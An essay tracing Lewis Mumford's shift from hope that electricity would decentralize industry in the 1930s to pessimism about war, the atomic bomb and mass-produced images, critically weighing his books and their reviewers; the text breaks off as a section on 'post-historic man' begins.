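# Lewis Mumford's change of mind about the machine, 1934–1970

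## Why Mumford expected electricity to decentralize life (1934–1938)

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American critic and historian of buildings, cities and machines. In the 1930s he thought that electric power, light metals and applied science could undo much of the harm of the coal age by letting industry and people spread out from the crowded cities. By 1970 he was describing modern technology as one centralized system of power that threatened to turn people into its parts. The usual explanation for the change is the Second World War. *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, an *Invention & Technology* article on the electrical utopias of the 1920s, attributes his deep pessimism to seeing scientists join the military to build the atomic bomb. Whether that is right depends partly on how hopeful he was in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and *The Culture of Cities* (1938).

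Mumford, who called himself a generalist, was the *New Yorker*'s architecture critic and had already published several books of cultural and architectural history. His mentor was Patrick Geddes, a Scottish sociologist and regional planner. In a note to *The Culture of Cities*, Mumford says that he began collecting material for the book in 1915, "under the stimulus of Patrick Geddes", and that he based it on first-hand surveys, beginning with New York and its hinterland. He also took the outline of a history of industry from Geddes.

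When *Technics and Civilization* appeared, very few surveys of the whole development of technology existed, as Antoine Picon notes in his preface to the French edition, *Technique et civilisation*. Mumford used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the skills, habits, wishes and goals that shape their use, so a new motor is only part of a new technics.

Mumford's account, reprinted in *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology from Eotechnic to Paleotechnic*, divides the last thousand years into three overlapping phases. Geddes had separated an older industrial order, the paleotechnic, from a newer one, the neotechnic. Mumford added an earlier phase, the eotechnic, or dawn age, which ran on water and wood from about 1000 to 1750. When the Domesday Book was compiled, England had about five thousand water mills, roughly one for every four hundred people, and power was spread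 along the streams. The paleotechnic phase followed, using coal and iron, and reached its height in England around 1850. The neotechnic phase uses electricity and alloys. Scientists had made most of its basic discoveries by 1850, and power stations and telephones followed before 1900, but Mumford declined to call it a period because "it has not yet developed its own form and organization."

Mumford saw coal as an interruption in the development of decentralized industry. Textile mills first reached their enormous eighteenth-century output on water power, and an efficient water turbine existed by 1832. With a little more time, he thought, water might have powered industry until electricity was ready.

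### From the steam engine to the electric motor

Mumford's case begins with the practical limits of steam. A steam engine needs a stoker and an engineer in constant attendance, so an owner does better with one large engine that never stops than with twenty small ones that run when needed. Steam also condenses in long pipes, which makes it hard to send power far, so engineers crowded as many machines as they could along a single turning shaft, whether or not that position suited the work. *A Wrong Turn*, a chapter of industrial history that quotes Mumford at length, describes the resulting long rows of machines under a forest of leather belts.

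Steam power also lengthened the working day, because mill owners wanted a return on their expensive engines. A midsummer working day in fifteenth-century England had lasted fourteen or fifteen hours, with up to three hours for meals and rest. In the new mill towns it was often sixteen hours all year round, with one hour off. The railroads concentrated population at their ports, junctions and terminal cities. Eventually, Mumford thought, industrialists came to admire size for its own sake: "Bigger was another way of saying better."

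Mumford blamed steam only in part for this concentration, since it had strengthened an older tendency. The division of labor had already pushed manufacturers toward large plants, and London, Paris and Amsterdam had swollen in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when money and political power gathered there.

An electric motor removes the technical reasons for crowding. Because a small motor can still be efficient, each machine can have its own. The machine can then stand where the work requires, run at its own speed and stop when nobody needs it. Removing the drive belts also lets in more light. The current can come from a local turbine or a distant station, and almost any source of energy can produce it. Mumford concluded that, for the first time since the steam engine, the small shop could compete "on even terms with the larger unit", at least on technical grounds.

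Mumford extended his argument from the workshop to whole regions. He thought hydroelectric power could turn isolated mountain districts into planned industrial regions, while the automobile, the radio and the telephone would keep a scattered population in touch. Invention & Technology recounts that he quoted with approval a geographer who thought lawn-mower parts could come from farmhouses instead of the crowded homes of Philadelphia. He even expected industrial leadership to pass from the coal countries to Asia, Africa and South America, which were rich in water power.

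Mumford's best example is flour. On pages 224–225 he compares a household electric grain grinder with the huge mills of Minneapolis. He concedes that the grinder is less efficient, but it lets a household grind whole wheat flour as needed. This flour spoils if it waits too long between mill and kitchen, which is why distant mills sell bolted (sifted) white flour instead. More generally, he says, a small plant saves on transport, has less overhead in permanent staff and equipment, can work irregular hours, and avoids red tape because people can talk face to face.

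These costs go beyond the price of grinding wheat, and Mumford was right to count them. But he gives no prices in the passage and leaves out the cost of a grinder in every kitchen and the time spent running it. *A Wrong Turn* reports figures from 1938 by Ralph Borsodi, an American advocate of home production. By his reckoning, flour from a local custom mill cost about half as much as flour from a giant Minneapolis mill, and flour from a small electric household mill was cheaper still. Borsodi was a campaigner, so his figures should be treated with some caution, but they suggest that the comparison was worth making at the prices of the day.

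The history of the Minneapolis mills fits Mumford's theory less well. Alison Watts, writing in *Minnesota History*, ranks the water power of St. Anthony Falls among the most important causes of the city's milling industry. Water power, which Mumford associated with the dispersed industry of the eotechnic period, had helped concentrate milling in one city. According to the reference article *Flour Milling*, the decisive savings came from an automatic system of steel rollers, which favored the companies that adopted it first and on a large scale. Those companies also invested in grain elevators and a railroad to secure their wheat. Small mills could hardly compete, and all this happened while steam and water still drove most of the industry. A cheap electric motor would have given the small miller a better drive, but it would not have removed the large companies' advantages in rollers, elevators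 and rail transport.

The economic historian Arthur Birnie agrees with Mumford that steam, unlike electricity, naturally leads to concentration, and he holds steam primarily responsible for the growth of the factory as a technical unit. But he gives a separate reason for large output, which is that any power-driven machinery spreads its standing costs over more goods when it runs at full capacity. This reason applies to electric machinery too. Mumford would presumably reply that a small plant has fewer standing costs to spread, which is true of a kitchen grinder but much less true of an aluminum works.

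### New means, old purposes

By 1934 electric motors had been in use for decades, yet big factories remained. Mumford addressed this problem in a section called "The Present Pseudomorph". The term comes from geology, by way of Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, and describes a rock that keeps its shape while different minerals replace its original ones. Mumford thought that electricity had similarly entered an industrial structure built by coal, finance and war without changing its shape. He described the present order as "Paleotechnic purposes with neotechnic means."

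Mumford's examples included electrified railroads and Soviet Russia. Lenin had made electrification half the definition of communism, yet Mumford found the same worship of size in Russia, along with a military style of management in both government and industry. He even said that civilization had "not yet entered the neotechnic phase."

*Technics and Civilization* predicts that electricity will allow people to live and work in smaller places if they change their institutions and aims. The historian Aaron Sachs's *Back to the Neotechnic Future* (2014), an invented conversation built from Mumford's real sentences, quotes his plainest statement of this condition: "The gains in technics are never registered automatically in society". Mumford adds that they need equally skillful inventions in politics. He expected harm where the condition was not met. He wrote that the chances of disruption and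 chaos had grown to the extent that the new industry's powers had gone to "the miner, the financier, the militarist". He judged radio and talking pictures more dangerous than beneficial for the moment, because a leader can address millions who, unlike people at a local meeting, cannot answer back.

Mumford therefore qualified his hope with a warning from the start. The book explains less well who would bring about the political change. Mumford hoped that scientists and engineers would replace financiers and soldiers as the directors of industry, and assumed they would serve better ends.

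A Marxist critic attacked this weak point within months. In *A New Technics*, a review for the Trotskyist journal *New International*, John G. Wright (1934) accused Mumford of making "spirits" the prime movers of society. He was referring to Mumford's belief that life is "internally teleological", meaning that living things have built-in purposes. Wright also objected to Mumford's treatment of class. Mumford had argued that national conflict cut across class conflict and that nationalism tamed the working class after 1850. Wright thought this removed the only force that could overturn the old order and replaced it with slogans such as "Socialize Creation!"

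The jibe about spirits is unfair to much of the book. Mumford admiringly quotes Marx on how specialization cripples workers, and he names starvation, ignorance and the monopoly of land among the foundations of factory discipline. But if vested interests are as strong as he says, a change of values among scientists looks like a weak remedy, and he suggests little else that could bring about the change he wants.

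Wright's other main objection was to Mumford's account of value. Mumford held that genuine value lies in the power to sustain life, so lemon juice on a long voyage may be worth more than a great weight of meat. "With one squirt of lemon juice Mumford overthrows the whole science of economics", Wright wrote. He meant that usefulness and market price are different things, as Marx had known. Wright doesn't discuss electricity, but his objection also applies to the grain grinder. Fresh whole wheat flour may well be better food, but a small mill stays in business only if buyers will pay what that flour costs, or if some public body decides that they should have it anyway. Mumford moves between the two kinds of value without saying so. He could answer that he wanted an economy that no longer measured value by price, but then the small shop could compete only once that economy existed.

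### Giant Power

Pennsylvania had already argued over a plan to decentralize life with electricity nine years before Mumford's book. In 1925 Governor Gifford Pinchot proposed the plan, called Giant Power, to the state's General Assembly. Invention & Technology describes a system in which enormous power stations at the mouths of coal mines in the west of the state would send current over high-voltage lines to the industrial east, with branch lines serving small cities and farms on the way. The state would set up and closely regulate new companies to own the stations and main lines. Pinchot predicted that electricity would reverse the growth of slum cities and mass factory labor. He also warned of an "evil spider", a private monopoly that would spread across state lines beyond the reach of any one government.

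Mumford contributed to *The Survey* magazine's two special issues on Giant Power (1924) and regional planning (1925), and he too wanted coal turned into electricity at the mine. He told Geddes that the planners understood the physical garden city well enough but were attempting "a program of civilization-building, in which we are, relatively, duffers".

Various interests opposed Giant Power and the state never carried it out, so its failure cannot show whether farms and small towns would have flourished with electricity. But Pinchot's plan for bringing small motors to scattered users called for giant stations, long trunk lines and a strong public authority to control them. Electricity is easy to divide among small users, but supplying it favors large systems. *American Genesis*, a history of American technology, lists what the real power systems of the period included besides dynamos and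 lamps: hydroelectric dams, load-dispatching centers, utility companies, engineering consultants and brokerage houses. Mumford's argument about the motor is sound as far as it goes, but it covers only how electricity is used, not how it is supplied.

Henry Ford came closer to running an experiment in the early 1920s, when he converted old mills near Detroit into small hydroelectric factories. Seventeen men made screws and carburetor parts at Nankin Mill, 150 women made generator cutouts at Phoenix, and 350 men made valves at Northville. Ford let workers off for planting and harvest. He claimed lower costs than at his Highland Park plant, although the village factories would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. All the parts went back to Highland Park and River Rouge for assembly, and Ford kept firm central control, so these small electric workshops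 operated in the countryside without giving their workers any independence.

Elsewhere electricity mostly served the cities. It ran the elevators in tall buildings and the subways that brought workers in. Californian power lines carried current from remote country to the growing towns, while private utilities neglected rural customers because they brought in little revenue. Invention & Technology concludes that people with a stake in cities and big factories adapted the new power to their own ends, which is close to what Mumford meant by a pseudomorph.

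On a stronger view, small production would have won if governments had stayed out of the way. *A Wrong Turn* argues that federal support for the railroads, including twelve million acres of land for the Union Pacific alone, created a national market that artificially favored mass producers. It also cites Michael Piore and Charles Sabel, who described two ways of using electric machinery, to extend a craftsman's skill or to replace it with specialized equipment. Manufacturers mostly took the second, though districts such as Emilia-Romagna in Italy followed the first. The Italian case is good evidence that small electric industry can work, but the claim that it would have been cheaper overall in America rests on a guess, because nobody has added up the costs. On the evidence here, electricity permits small units and removes one old obstacle to them, but it does not favor them strongly enough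 to overcome cheap long-distance transport, specialized machinery and owners who prefer to stay large.

### The city of 1938

*The Culture of Cities* (1938) moves the argument from the factory to the region. Mumford described the two books as complementary, and he now wrote of a "biotechnic" order, in which technology would follow the needs of living things. He had already suggested this idea in 1934, when he said that engineers had begun to make machines more like organisms and predicted that invention and social change would slow as a result. The fifth chapter of the 1938 book builds up the region from its landscape and economy and closes with a section called "Power as Region-Builder". Mumford wanted such regions to have networks of cities of limited size, separated by open country and connected by trains. Small early examples already existed at Letchworth in England and Radburn in New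 Jersey. He wanted each community to center on the home and the school.

The chapter just before this plan is the darkest in the book. It follows the growth of the giant city, or megalopolis, through congestion, bureaucracy and the defacement of nature to sections titled "A Brief Outline of Hell" and "Phenomena of the End". Thomas Fisher, who introduced the 2016 edition of *The Culture of Cities*, summarizes Mumford's forecast that a megalopolis that keeps growing will become a "tyrannopolis" under dictators and gangsters, and finally a necropolis, a city of the dead. Mumford then turns to "Possibilities of Renewal" and presents the regional plan as the way out. The reviewer Ernest Griffith called the book a "great and terrible indictment of our existing culture".

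Fisher thinks the main weakness is that Mumford doesn't explain how to get from one city to the other. He asks how those who profit from the present arrangement would ever allow the change, and he finds Mumford relying on a transformation in how people think. Wright made the same complaint, though Fisher is a much friendlier reader. Mumford did not think the better outcome was likely to arrive unaided. In his note to the 1938 book, written a year before the war began in Europe and seven years before the atomic bomb, he spoke of "the barbarous mechanisms and the mechanized barbarisms" that already threatened the existence of civilization.

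## The Condition of Man, the war and the atomic bomb (1944–1959)

Mumford published *The Condition of Man* in May 1944. The book is far gloomier about modern technology than *Technics and Civilization*, but the atomic bomb cannot be the reason, because the bombing of Hiroshima came fifteen months later. Mumford's son Geddes died fighting in Italy in 1944. According to the Dictionary of Art Historians' *Mumford, Lewis*, Mumford heard of the death after leaving Stanford University for New York. An encyclopedia entry titled *Mumford, Lewis* connects his change of outlook with this death and the atomic bombings. Grief may well have darkened what he wrote afterward, but the central idea of the 1944 book, that mechanized life produces a wish for destruction, had already appeared in *The Culture of Cities* six years earlier.

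*The Condition of Man* is the third volume of the series that began with the 1934 book, and it turns from machines and cities to the people who made them. Time, in a mixed review, described its 467 pages as running from the tablets of Moses to the New Deal. Mumford's standard throughout is balance, the idea he had learned from Patrick Geddes that a person should use every human capacity fully and none to excess. He thought the Greeks had come closest to this and that Jesus had tried again by freeing people from compulsion. Later generations, in his view, had spoiled even their best ideas by overdoing them, and he judged his own age the most unbalanced of all.

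### The denied half of the personality

Mumford took his account of the modern mind from Sigmund Freud but altered it considerably. Freud divided the mind into the id, a person's inborn drives; the ego, which deals with the outside world; and the super-ego, the moral standards a person takes in from society. For Freud, the super-ego forbids much of what the id demands, and the conflict never ends. *Technics and (para)praxis* (Swer, 2004) explains that Mumford saw both the id and the super-ego more favorably. He included love and the urge to create in the id along with sex. He also thought that a healthy super-ego gives people something to live up to, and compared it to a nurturing mother rather than Freud's threatening father.

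Mumford thought the modern West had acquired the wrong super-ego, one that valued calculation, order and power but not feeling. Without a better ideal, the ego accepted things as they were. The id's energy went into shopping and amusement, which did not satisfy it, and pressure built up. Mumford expected this kind of repression to end in the destruction of the personality or in "an explosive discharge of the id elements". He thought the result would be worse than any earlier barbarism, because civilized people would add their technology and organization to the animal energies that everyone shares.

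In 1934 Mumford had blamed mainly institutions and the people who ran them. By 1944 he thought the trouble lay in the personality itself. This left much less room for his earlier hopes, since a person who craves power will bring that craving to a small electric workshop as readily as to a steam mill. In a passage from *The Condition of Man* reprinted in the Philosophical Society's *Lewis Mumford*, he says that a philosophy that "gave scope to a power personality" had largely offset the gains in technics.

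Mumford also came to think less of the scientists and engineers he had once wanted to run industry. A hostile review in Partisan Review (1944) observed that the new book treats the technician, along with the businessman and the promoter, as a symbol of a disintegrating society. Mumford even criticizes the telephone, which he had welcomed in 1934, for wasting time. Time magazine quotes his complaint that it had killed the "far more economic memorandum or postcard".

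Mumford did not conclude that the situation was hopeless, because he disagreed with Freud about its cause. Late in life Freud had proposed a death instinct, an inborn drive toward self-destruction that people can redirect against others but never remove. Swer (2003), in *The road to Necropolis*, shows that Mumford accepted Freud's description of the symptoms but rejected his biological explanation. In *The Culture of Cities* Mumford had already called the death wish "a historic phenomenon, time-conditioned, place-conditioned, culture-conditioned". If a culture has produced the wish, a different culture might cure it. This is also why he tried to treat a present illness by writing a history. He thought that a people in crisis must face its collective past, much as a neurotic patient must face a personal one.

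The diagnosis is older still. In 1928 Mumford accepted an assignment to write a biography of Herman Melville, and he later said that the work had freed him from a "pious belief in the progressive solubility of all human problems through science and technology". *The Autobiographical Writings of Lewis Mumford* (Novak, 1988) accepts this account. But Mumford was looking back after decades of writing against the machine and may have tidied the story, so the biography itself is better evidence. In it he read *Moby-Dick* as a picture of a divided modern self, whose practical, scientific half was "bent on conquest and knowledge" and had separated from its imaginative half. That is the argument of 1944 in outline. He had it before he wrote his most hopeful pages on electric power, and for years he held both the hope and the fear.

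The war mattered to *The Condition of Man* (1944) because Mumford treated Nazi cruelty as the fullest expression of a danger he had already described.

### The charge of obscurantism

Partisan Review titled its review *The Armed Obscurantist*. The reviewer thought Mumford suspected rationalism everywhere and did not "recognize the efficacy of rational thought". The main evidence was a sentence in which Mumford says that everything people know or believe about the physical world results from their own personal and social development. The reviewer argued that, if this were true, no two people could know the same thing and scientific method would be an illusion.

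That does not follow, because Mumford was describing where knowledge comes from, which leaves open whether it is true. Two people with quite different histories can learn the same chemistry, though each learns it in a particular school and century. Mumford also did not want impulse to rule. The sociologist Morris Ginsberg, who reviewed the book more favorably in *The Future of Western Civilisation* (The Spectator, 1945), reports that Mumford counted theories that put brute impulse before reason among the dangers to the West. In Mumford's psychology, an id without guidance produces barbarism, and the aim is "a working harmony" among the three parts of the mind.

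The charge is fairer when applied to Mumford's objection to Freud's aim of making the ego more independent of the super-ego. Ginsberg answered that Freud was not recommending selfishness but wanted more conscious, rational control over the parts of conscience that work blindly. Mumford wanted a better super-ego instead, so he trusted ideals more than Freud did and the reasoning ego less. He needed a way to tell good ideals from bad ones, because the Nazis also offered people something to live up to. His test was whether an ideal serves the whole person and the community, but people who disagree about politics usually also disagree about which ideals do that.

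Both reviewers also doubted Mumford's account of the Middle Ages as a time when society had achieved something like balance. The Partisan Review reviewer asked for proof that the medieval laborer was better off than the modern one. Ginsberg, who admired Mumford's learning, thought that "synthesis" described the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas well but medieval society poorly, and that Mumford relied too much on literary men for evidence of how people lived. This is a serious weakness, because Mumford needed some proof that whole societies, not just a few philosophers, can live in balance.

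Ginsberg also objected that Mumford lumped all Western societies together. Britain and the United States were as mechanized as Germany, and neither had become fascist. Mumford's answer in the book was that the other countries suffered from a "passive barbarism", a moral inertia that had kept them from acting in time. This seems a little too convenient, since it lets him count both violence and the failure to resist it as symptoms of the same problem.

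Ginsberg still found Mumford hopeful about the future. Mumford believed an age of expansion was giving way to one of stability, in which people could develop more evenly. He wanted an economy that aimed at biological, social and personal satisfactions instead of profit. But he put "orientation" before "organisation" and admitted he had no easy formula for renewal. Ginsberg thought he had not seriously faced how to bring renewal about. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Mumford's friend Catherine Bauer told him more bluntly that he was always seeking a messiah to begin some spiritual transformation, and the remark stung him into a vehement reply.

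### From "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!" to *In the Name of Sanity*

Mumford was criticizing nuclear weapons by 1946, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A Brief Biography*. In March of that year the *Saturday Review of Literature* published his essay "Gentlemen: You Are Mad!", in which he called the generals, scientists and politicians in charge of the American atomic program madmen. He was most alarmed that they were preparing the destruction of humanity while calmly believing they were sane and responsible. In the essay he applied his 1944 argument to particular officials: they reasoned competently about means but had stopped asking what the means were for.

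In *Values for Survival* (1946), Mumford keeps the psychological explanation, writing that the forces of destruction lie "in the depths of man's unconscious life" and that people project them onto the world outside. Geselbracht's *Recovering the New World Dream* records that, also in 1946, he summed up his lifetime as a period of "mechanism, militarism, and mammonism", which puts the bomb in a longer history of war and money. He did not think that Germany's defeat had ended fascism. In *The Nature of Fascism*, a lecture to college seniors, Mumford (1948) warned that fascist tendencies were still alive in all nations.

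By 1954 both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and Mumford was making specific proposals. The Kirkus review of *In the Name of Sanity* lists a year's armistice, an end to military secrecy and the destruction of America's bombs, even in the face of Russian aggression. He also suggested a world equalization fund. The reviewer sympathized but predicted that many readers would call the ideas impractical.

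Mumford also protested publicly. In August 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, he was one of twelve people who signed a condemnation of the use of the atomic bomb in the *New York Times*. The signers included the labor leader A. Philip Randolph and the pacifist A. J. Muste (Smith, 2024, *letter to editor*). In a Quaker pamphlet, Mumford (1958) warned of "biological degradation" as well as extermination. The public was by then worried about radioactive fallout from tests, and he thought the weapons were already doing harm without a war.

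### Extermination before the atomic bomb

Mumford's *The Morals of Extermination* appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in October 1959, and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, reprinted it as a pamphlet. Mumford mainly argued that Americans had accepted mass killing as a method of war before anyone had an atomic bomb, and that they had to go back to the point where they accepted it.

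Mumford began with theorists of air power such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who thought that bombers could replace a large army by attacking civilians and breaking a nation's will to resist. Mussolini acted on the idea in Abyssinia, and Hitler in Warsaw and Rotterdam, to the horror of the democracies. In the middle of the war, Britain and the United States adopted it too, under the name of "obliteration bombing". Mumford compared this to the duel in *Hamlet*, in which Hamlet picks up the sword that Laertes has poisoned.

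Mumford dated the change to about 1942. He recalled that a memorandum circulated among military advisers in Washington that spring on whether incendiary raids on Japanese cities were morally justifiable. According to the memorandum, the raids might defeat Japan in one or two years, while orthodox methods might take five or ten. Mumford was astonished that officials had once debated the question seriously, and equally astonished that by 1959 almost everyone, including much of the clergy, took the answer for granted. When the bomb was ready, some of the scientists who had made it asked the government to hold it back. Mumford wrote that officials dismissed their pleas on the basis of a precedent "already three years in operation".

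Mumford's chief example is the firebombing of Tokyo, which he said burned more people alive in one night than the atomic bomb killed at either Hiroshima or Nagasaki. This is doubtful for Hiroshima, where estimates that include deaths in the following months are usually higher than the Tokyo toll. His argument requires only that the Tokyo raid killed civilians on the same scale, which it did. He went too far when he called the burning of Tokyo no different in principle from the Nazi extermination camps, because the Nazis murdered captives as an end in itself, whereas the Americans wanted a surrender and stopped when they got it. Mumford conceded that the aims were different but still condemned the method.

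Mumford also challenged Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, who had defended the atomic bombings by arguing that they shortened the war and saved perhaps more than a million American lives. Mumford did not dispute the number, but said an invading army could use the same reasoning to justify torturing its prisoners until the rest of the population gave in. This is the best argument in the essay because it works even if Stimson's estimate was right. Anyone who accepts the bombings but rejects the torture needs a reason other than the number of lives saved.

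In 1959 Mumford was still blaming a human choice for the preoccupation with nuclear weapons. He said that the decision to rely on extermination had led to this preoccupation, not the other way round, and that machines and weapons have no values except those that people give them. His dating is persuasive as an account of how the atomic bombings came to seem normal, but it exaggerates how restrained earlier wars had been. He named Genghis Khan as a rare exception to a long tradition of sparing civilians, when there were many more exceptions.

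Mumford listed the groups that defended the choice once it was made: the air force, the Atomic Energy Commission, large corporations, research centers and tens of thousands of scientists and technicians whose careers depended on the weapons. They worked in secret, beyond public criticism, in what he called totalitarian enclaves within a democracy. He later described nuclear weapons as part of a much larger system of power. The passage also shows that he had lost much of his old confidence in scientists. He still admired the physicists who told the Senate in the winter of 1945–1946 that Russia could have a bomb within five years, possibly three, and that only international agreement offered safety. But he said that the nuclear officials of the 1950s had repeatedly had to lower their estimate of safe exposure to radiation, and he distrusted their judgment outside their own field and sometimes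 within it.

Mumford replied to those who would rather die than live under communism that this was an honorable choice only while the damage was limited. If the Southern Confederacy had been wrong to fight to the end, he argued, a few generations could repair the mistake, but nobody could repair a nuclear war. No government had the right to make that choice for every later generation and for countries that had no say. Thirty years after his biography of Melville, he applied Moby-Dick to American policy, comparing those who claimed such a right to Captain Ahab and Russia to the white whale.

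Mumford asked the United States to give up mass extermination, whatever the provocation, and to stop its nuclear tests. He wanted international cooperation on a generous scale in place of the arms race, and he praised the Marshall Plan because the United States had offered aid to communist countries too. He thought the government should have held world conferences on nuclear energy with thinkers from every field, not only physicists. He denied that any of this meant surrender, but admitted that Russia might at first be tempted to extend its rule. He pointed out that the United States had accepted such losses in Czechoslovakia and Poland while it alone had the bomb.

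That is a good reply to anyone who thought the American monopoly had been all-powerful, but a weaker answer to deterrence, the argument that each side's bombs kept the other from using its own. Mumford thought an accident or a desperate government would sooner or later end that restraint, but he did not explain what a disarmed America should do if Russia kept its weapons and threatened to use them. He trusted that no government could resist a policy of mercy for long. He also doubted that popular pressure would change American policy in time, and looked instead to "great leadership, exerted at the right moment", which is much what Bauer had complained of in 1944.

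## Art and Technics and Mumford's verdict on his earlier hopes (1951–1963)

*The Conduct of Life* (1951) completed the series Mumford had begun in 1934, and it ends hopefully. The way forward would be hard, he wrote, but "it is the way toward life, and those who follow it will prevail". Zachary Loeb's *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* places two of the four volumes before the death of Mumford's son and the atomic bombings, and two after. This is wrong about the bombings, because three volumes came out before Hiroshima. The only one published afterward was *The Conduct of Life*, with its hopeful ending.

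In the same year Mumford gave six lectures at Columbia University, whose press published them as *Art and Technics* (1952). He started from the premise that people turn to technics out of a need for order and power over things, and to art out of a need to play, create freely and express their inner life through symbols such as words and images. "Technics" has a narrower meaning here than in 1934, since it leaves out people's wishes and goals. He thought modern society had let technics crowd out art. According to Kirkus Reviews, he reminded readers that man's friends included Orpheus, the musician of Greek myth, as well as Prometheus, who brought fire.

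### Symbols before tools

Mumford looked for support in prehistory, whereas his 1934 account had covered only the last thousand years. He judged the tools of the Aurignacian hunters of Ice Age Europe "extremely primitive", but thought many of their cave paintings were as good as the paintings of Sung China. Early people had also built elaborate languages when a handful of tools met their needs, and Egypt and Peru had complex civilizations before they had wheeled transport. If humans were above all tool-using animals, he argued, "this long backwardness in technics would be hard to account for".

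This evidence is weaker than Mumford made it sound. Stone lasts for tens of thousands of years and wood, hide and cord usually don't, so the surviving tools are a poor sample of what the hunters could make. Nobody knows how elaborate their language was. But the paintings do support the modest conclusion he needed, that people made symbols very early and put great skill into them. If toolmaking isn't the whole of human nature, a society that gives up everything else for it has chosen to do so and could choose differently.

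Mumford still thought people had learned a great deal from tools. No spell ever turned a block of flint into an arrowhead, so the toolmaker had to respect the material, and Mumford believed this humility had helped to keep people sane. He called the modern regard for usefulness "a notable human advance". Stefan Kac (2019), in *Mumford -- Art and Technics (ix)*, part of a blog series on the lectures, says Mumford's account describes what he has learned as a brass player from wrestling with his instruments. But Mumford also thought people had achieved most of their technical successes by sacrificing their other capacities. Few would choose a lifetime of mechanical work, and rulers long used mining to punish criminals.

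He also argued that people became mechanical before they built complicated machines. In the later days of handicraft, employers split a craft into small repeated operations and reduced each worker to "a magnified hand" or a magnified eye. Output rose, but Mumford said this meant "taking all the fun and interest and personal responsibility out of the operation". Inventors only later made automatic machines to take over the motions. The pin makers Adam Smith described in 1776, who each repeated one or two steps by hand, fit this order of events well.

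### From the woodcut to the flood of images

Printing is the central example in the lectures. Mumford pointed out that printers made woodcuts before anyone in Europe used movable type, so art came before practical use. This is less true of East Asia, where people printed Buddhist texts from wooden blocks centuries earlier.

The first European printers to use type doubted that it alone would please readers, so they added machine-made ornaments. In a passage reprinted as *Art and Technology*, Mumford says they should have left the page plain, because good machine art has "a certain reserve and underemphasis". A reader enjoys a well-made letter because it does its job. Someone has still chosen the letter's shape, though the printer no longer draws each one as a scribe did. Mumford thought that machine art moves most such choices to the first stage of design.

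He judged photography in the same way, by asking whether the photographer had any "leeway for choice and initiative". American photographers of the 1890s had imitated impressionist painting with soft, misty pictures. Better photographers respected the camera and waited for the moment when the light, the object and the lens suited their purpose, or found it only after developing a hundred indifferent prints. Mumford said that the machine's product becomes a work of art at that moment of choice. Kac objects that clay and paint limit an artist too, and that people may simply notice a machine's limits more easily. Kac may be right, but Mumford's test requires only that some choice remain.

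Mumford thought the trouble began with the number of images. Presses and cameras produce so many that nobody can give each one full attention, so people learn to half-look. He called this habit "a certain protective thickening of the hide". An image seen this way loses its meaning and leaves only a sensation. Anyone who wants to be noticed must then repeat the image more often or make it more startling, and viewers grow still less sensitive. In his words, "Faster and Faster" leads to "Louder and Louder" and finally to "Emptier and Emptier". The habit shields people from advertisements, but it also keeps them from giving great paintings the full attention they need.

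The result, he said, was a new race of "art-consumers", who grow up within the sound of the radio and the sight of the television screen and tour museums "in troops and legions". He thought they were never alone long enough to notice their own impulses. Mumford would rather have spent a few hours in India's Ajanta caves, which hold ancient Buddhist paintings, than a lifetime with the best reproductions of them. He was grateful for reproductions as "a hint and a promise" of the original, and they were part of how he knew the caves were worth visiting. But he admitted he might never get there. Most people were in the same position, and their real choice was between a reproduction and nothing.

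His account of dulled attention is plausible for advertising, where sellers compete to be noticed, but less convincing for modern art. Time reported that he used the first lecture to criticize twentieth-century painting, and he described the deepest symbols of the age as "dehumanized nightmares". One of his examples was Picasso's *Guernica*, which shows the bombing of a Spanish town in 1937. Kac (2021), in *Mumford—Art and Technics (xvi)*, answers that the attack itself explains the painting's violence, and that a great work is a poor guide to what is typical of its time. Kac also hears music's appeal to the senses growing stronger from Mozart to Mahler, well before the conditions Mumford described.

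Mumford attributed calmer art either to people "too fatuous or complacent" to notice what was happening or to recluses who had withdrawn from the world. No painting could count against this theory if anguished ones show that a society is sick and peaceful ones show only that the painter has not faced the sickness.

### Baxter's defense and the cure

In *Machines and People*, the New Zealand poet James K. Baxter (1953) denied that Mumford was a Luddite, a term taken from the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He admired Mumford for exposing the inhumanity of technological society without falling into "a blind antagonism to the machine". The passages on type and photography show that Baxter was right about this.

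Baxter found the core of the book in a passage that hardly mentions machines, where Mumford suggests that civilizations may have failed because of "accumulated perversions of the symbolic functions" and not because of famine, flood or disease. People become obsessed with money and neglect production. They revere the symbols of central government and neglect mutual aid in small communities, or they cling to the symbols of religion and forget the love that should give them life. This complicates the contrast between art and technics, since here symbols do the damage. Encouraging people to make more symbols would not be enough, because Mumford also needed a way to tell good ones from bad, just as he had needed one for ideals in 1944.

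Mumford's remedy was "purposeful selectivity", taking from the machine only what serves a human purpose, in the right amount and at the right time. With that discipline, he said, "nothing that the machine offers us, in any department, need embarrass us". He also wanted everyone to take part in making art. He thought machines had given people a false ideal of perfection, and that amateurs who could not match it were too ready to leave art to others. Kac agrees that musicians hold such an ideal but thinks it arose among the players themselves. Recordings spread it by letting players study the best performances of the past.

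Mumford also called expressive art "precious, difficult, occasional, in a word aristocratic", which seems to conflict with his wish for everyone to create. The two views are compatible if amateur practice teaches people how to look. Someone who has tried to draw a hand will see more in a master's drawing, and Mumford complained that art-consumers lacked even this much skill.

The larger difficulty is that Mumford prescribed personal discipline for a public problem. A person can turn off the radio but cannot take down the billboards, and by his own account repetition empties images of meaning "quite automatically". He says little about who would reduce the number of images. In a February 2026 review of the Russian edition, Polina Kolozaridi observes that he urges people to restore the primacy of the human personality without saying whose personality he means or how to do it. She found his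 tone arrogant at first but warmed to him when he wrote about caring for tools.

In 1934 Mumford had hoped that people would learn from the machine's order and precision. In 1951 he still valued those qualities in a plain page of type, but he thought that people mostly learned to be passive from living among the machine's products. He had already worried about attention in *Technics and Civilization*, predicting in a passage Kac also quotes that instant communication would bring "more numerous demands on attention and time" and weaken reflective thought. By 1951 Americans had more energy, food and goods than ever, but he saw "no commensurate improvement in the quality of our daily existence".

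### Post-historic man

In *The Transformations of Man* (1956), Mumford feared an outcome much worse than passive museum visitors. He called it "post-historic man," a name he borrowed from the American writer Roderick Seidenberg, who held that conscious intelligence was gradually replacing instinct and custom in human affairs.

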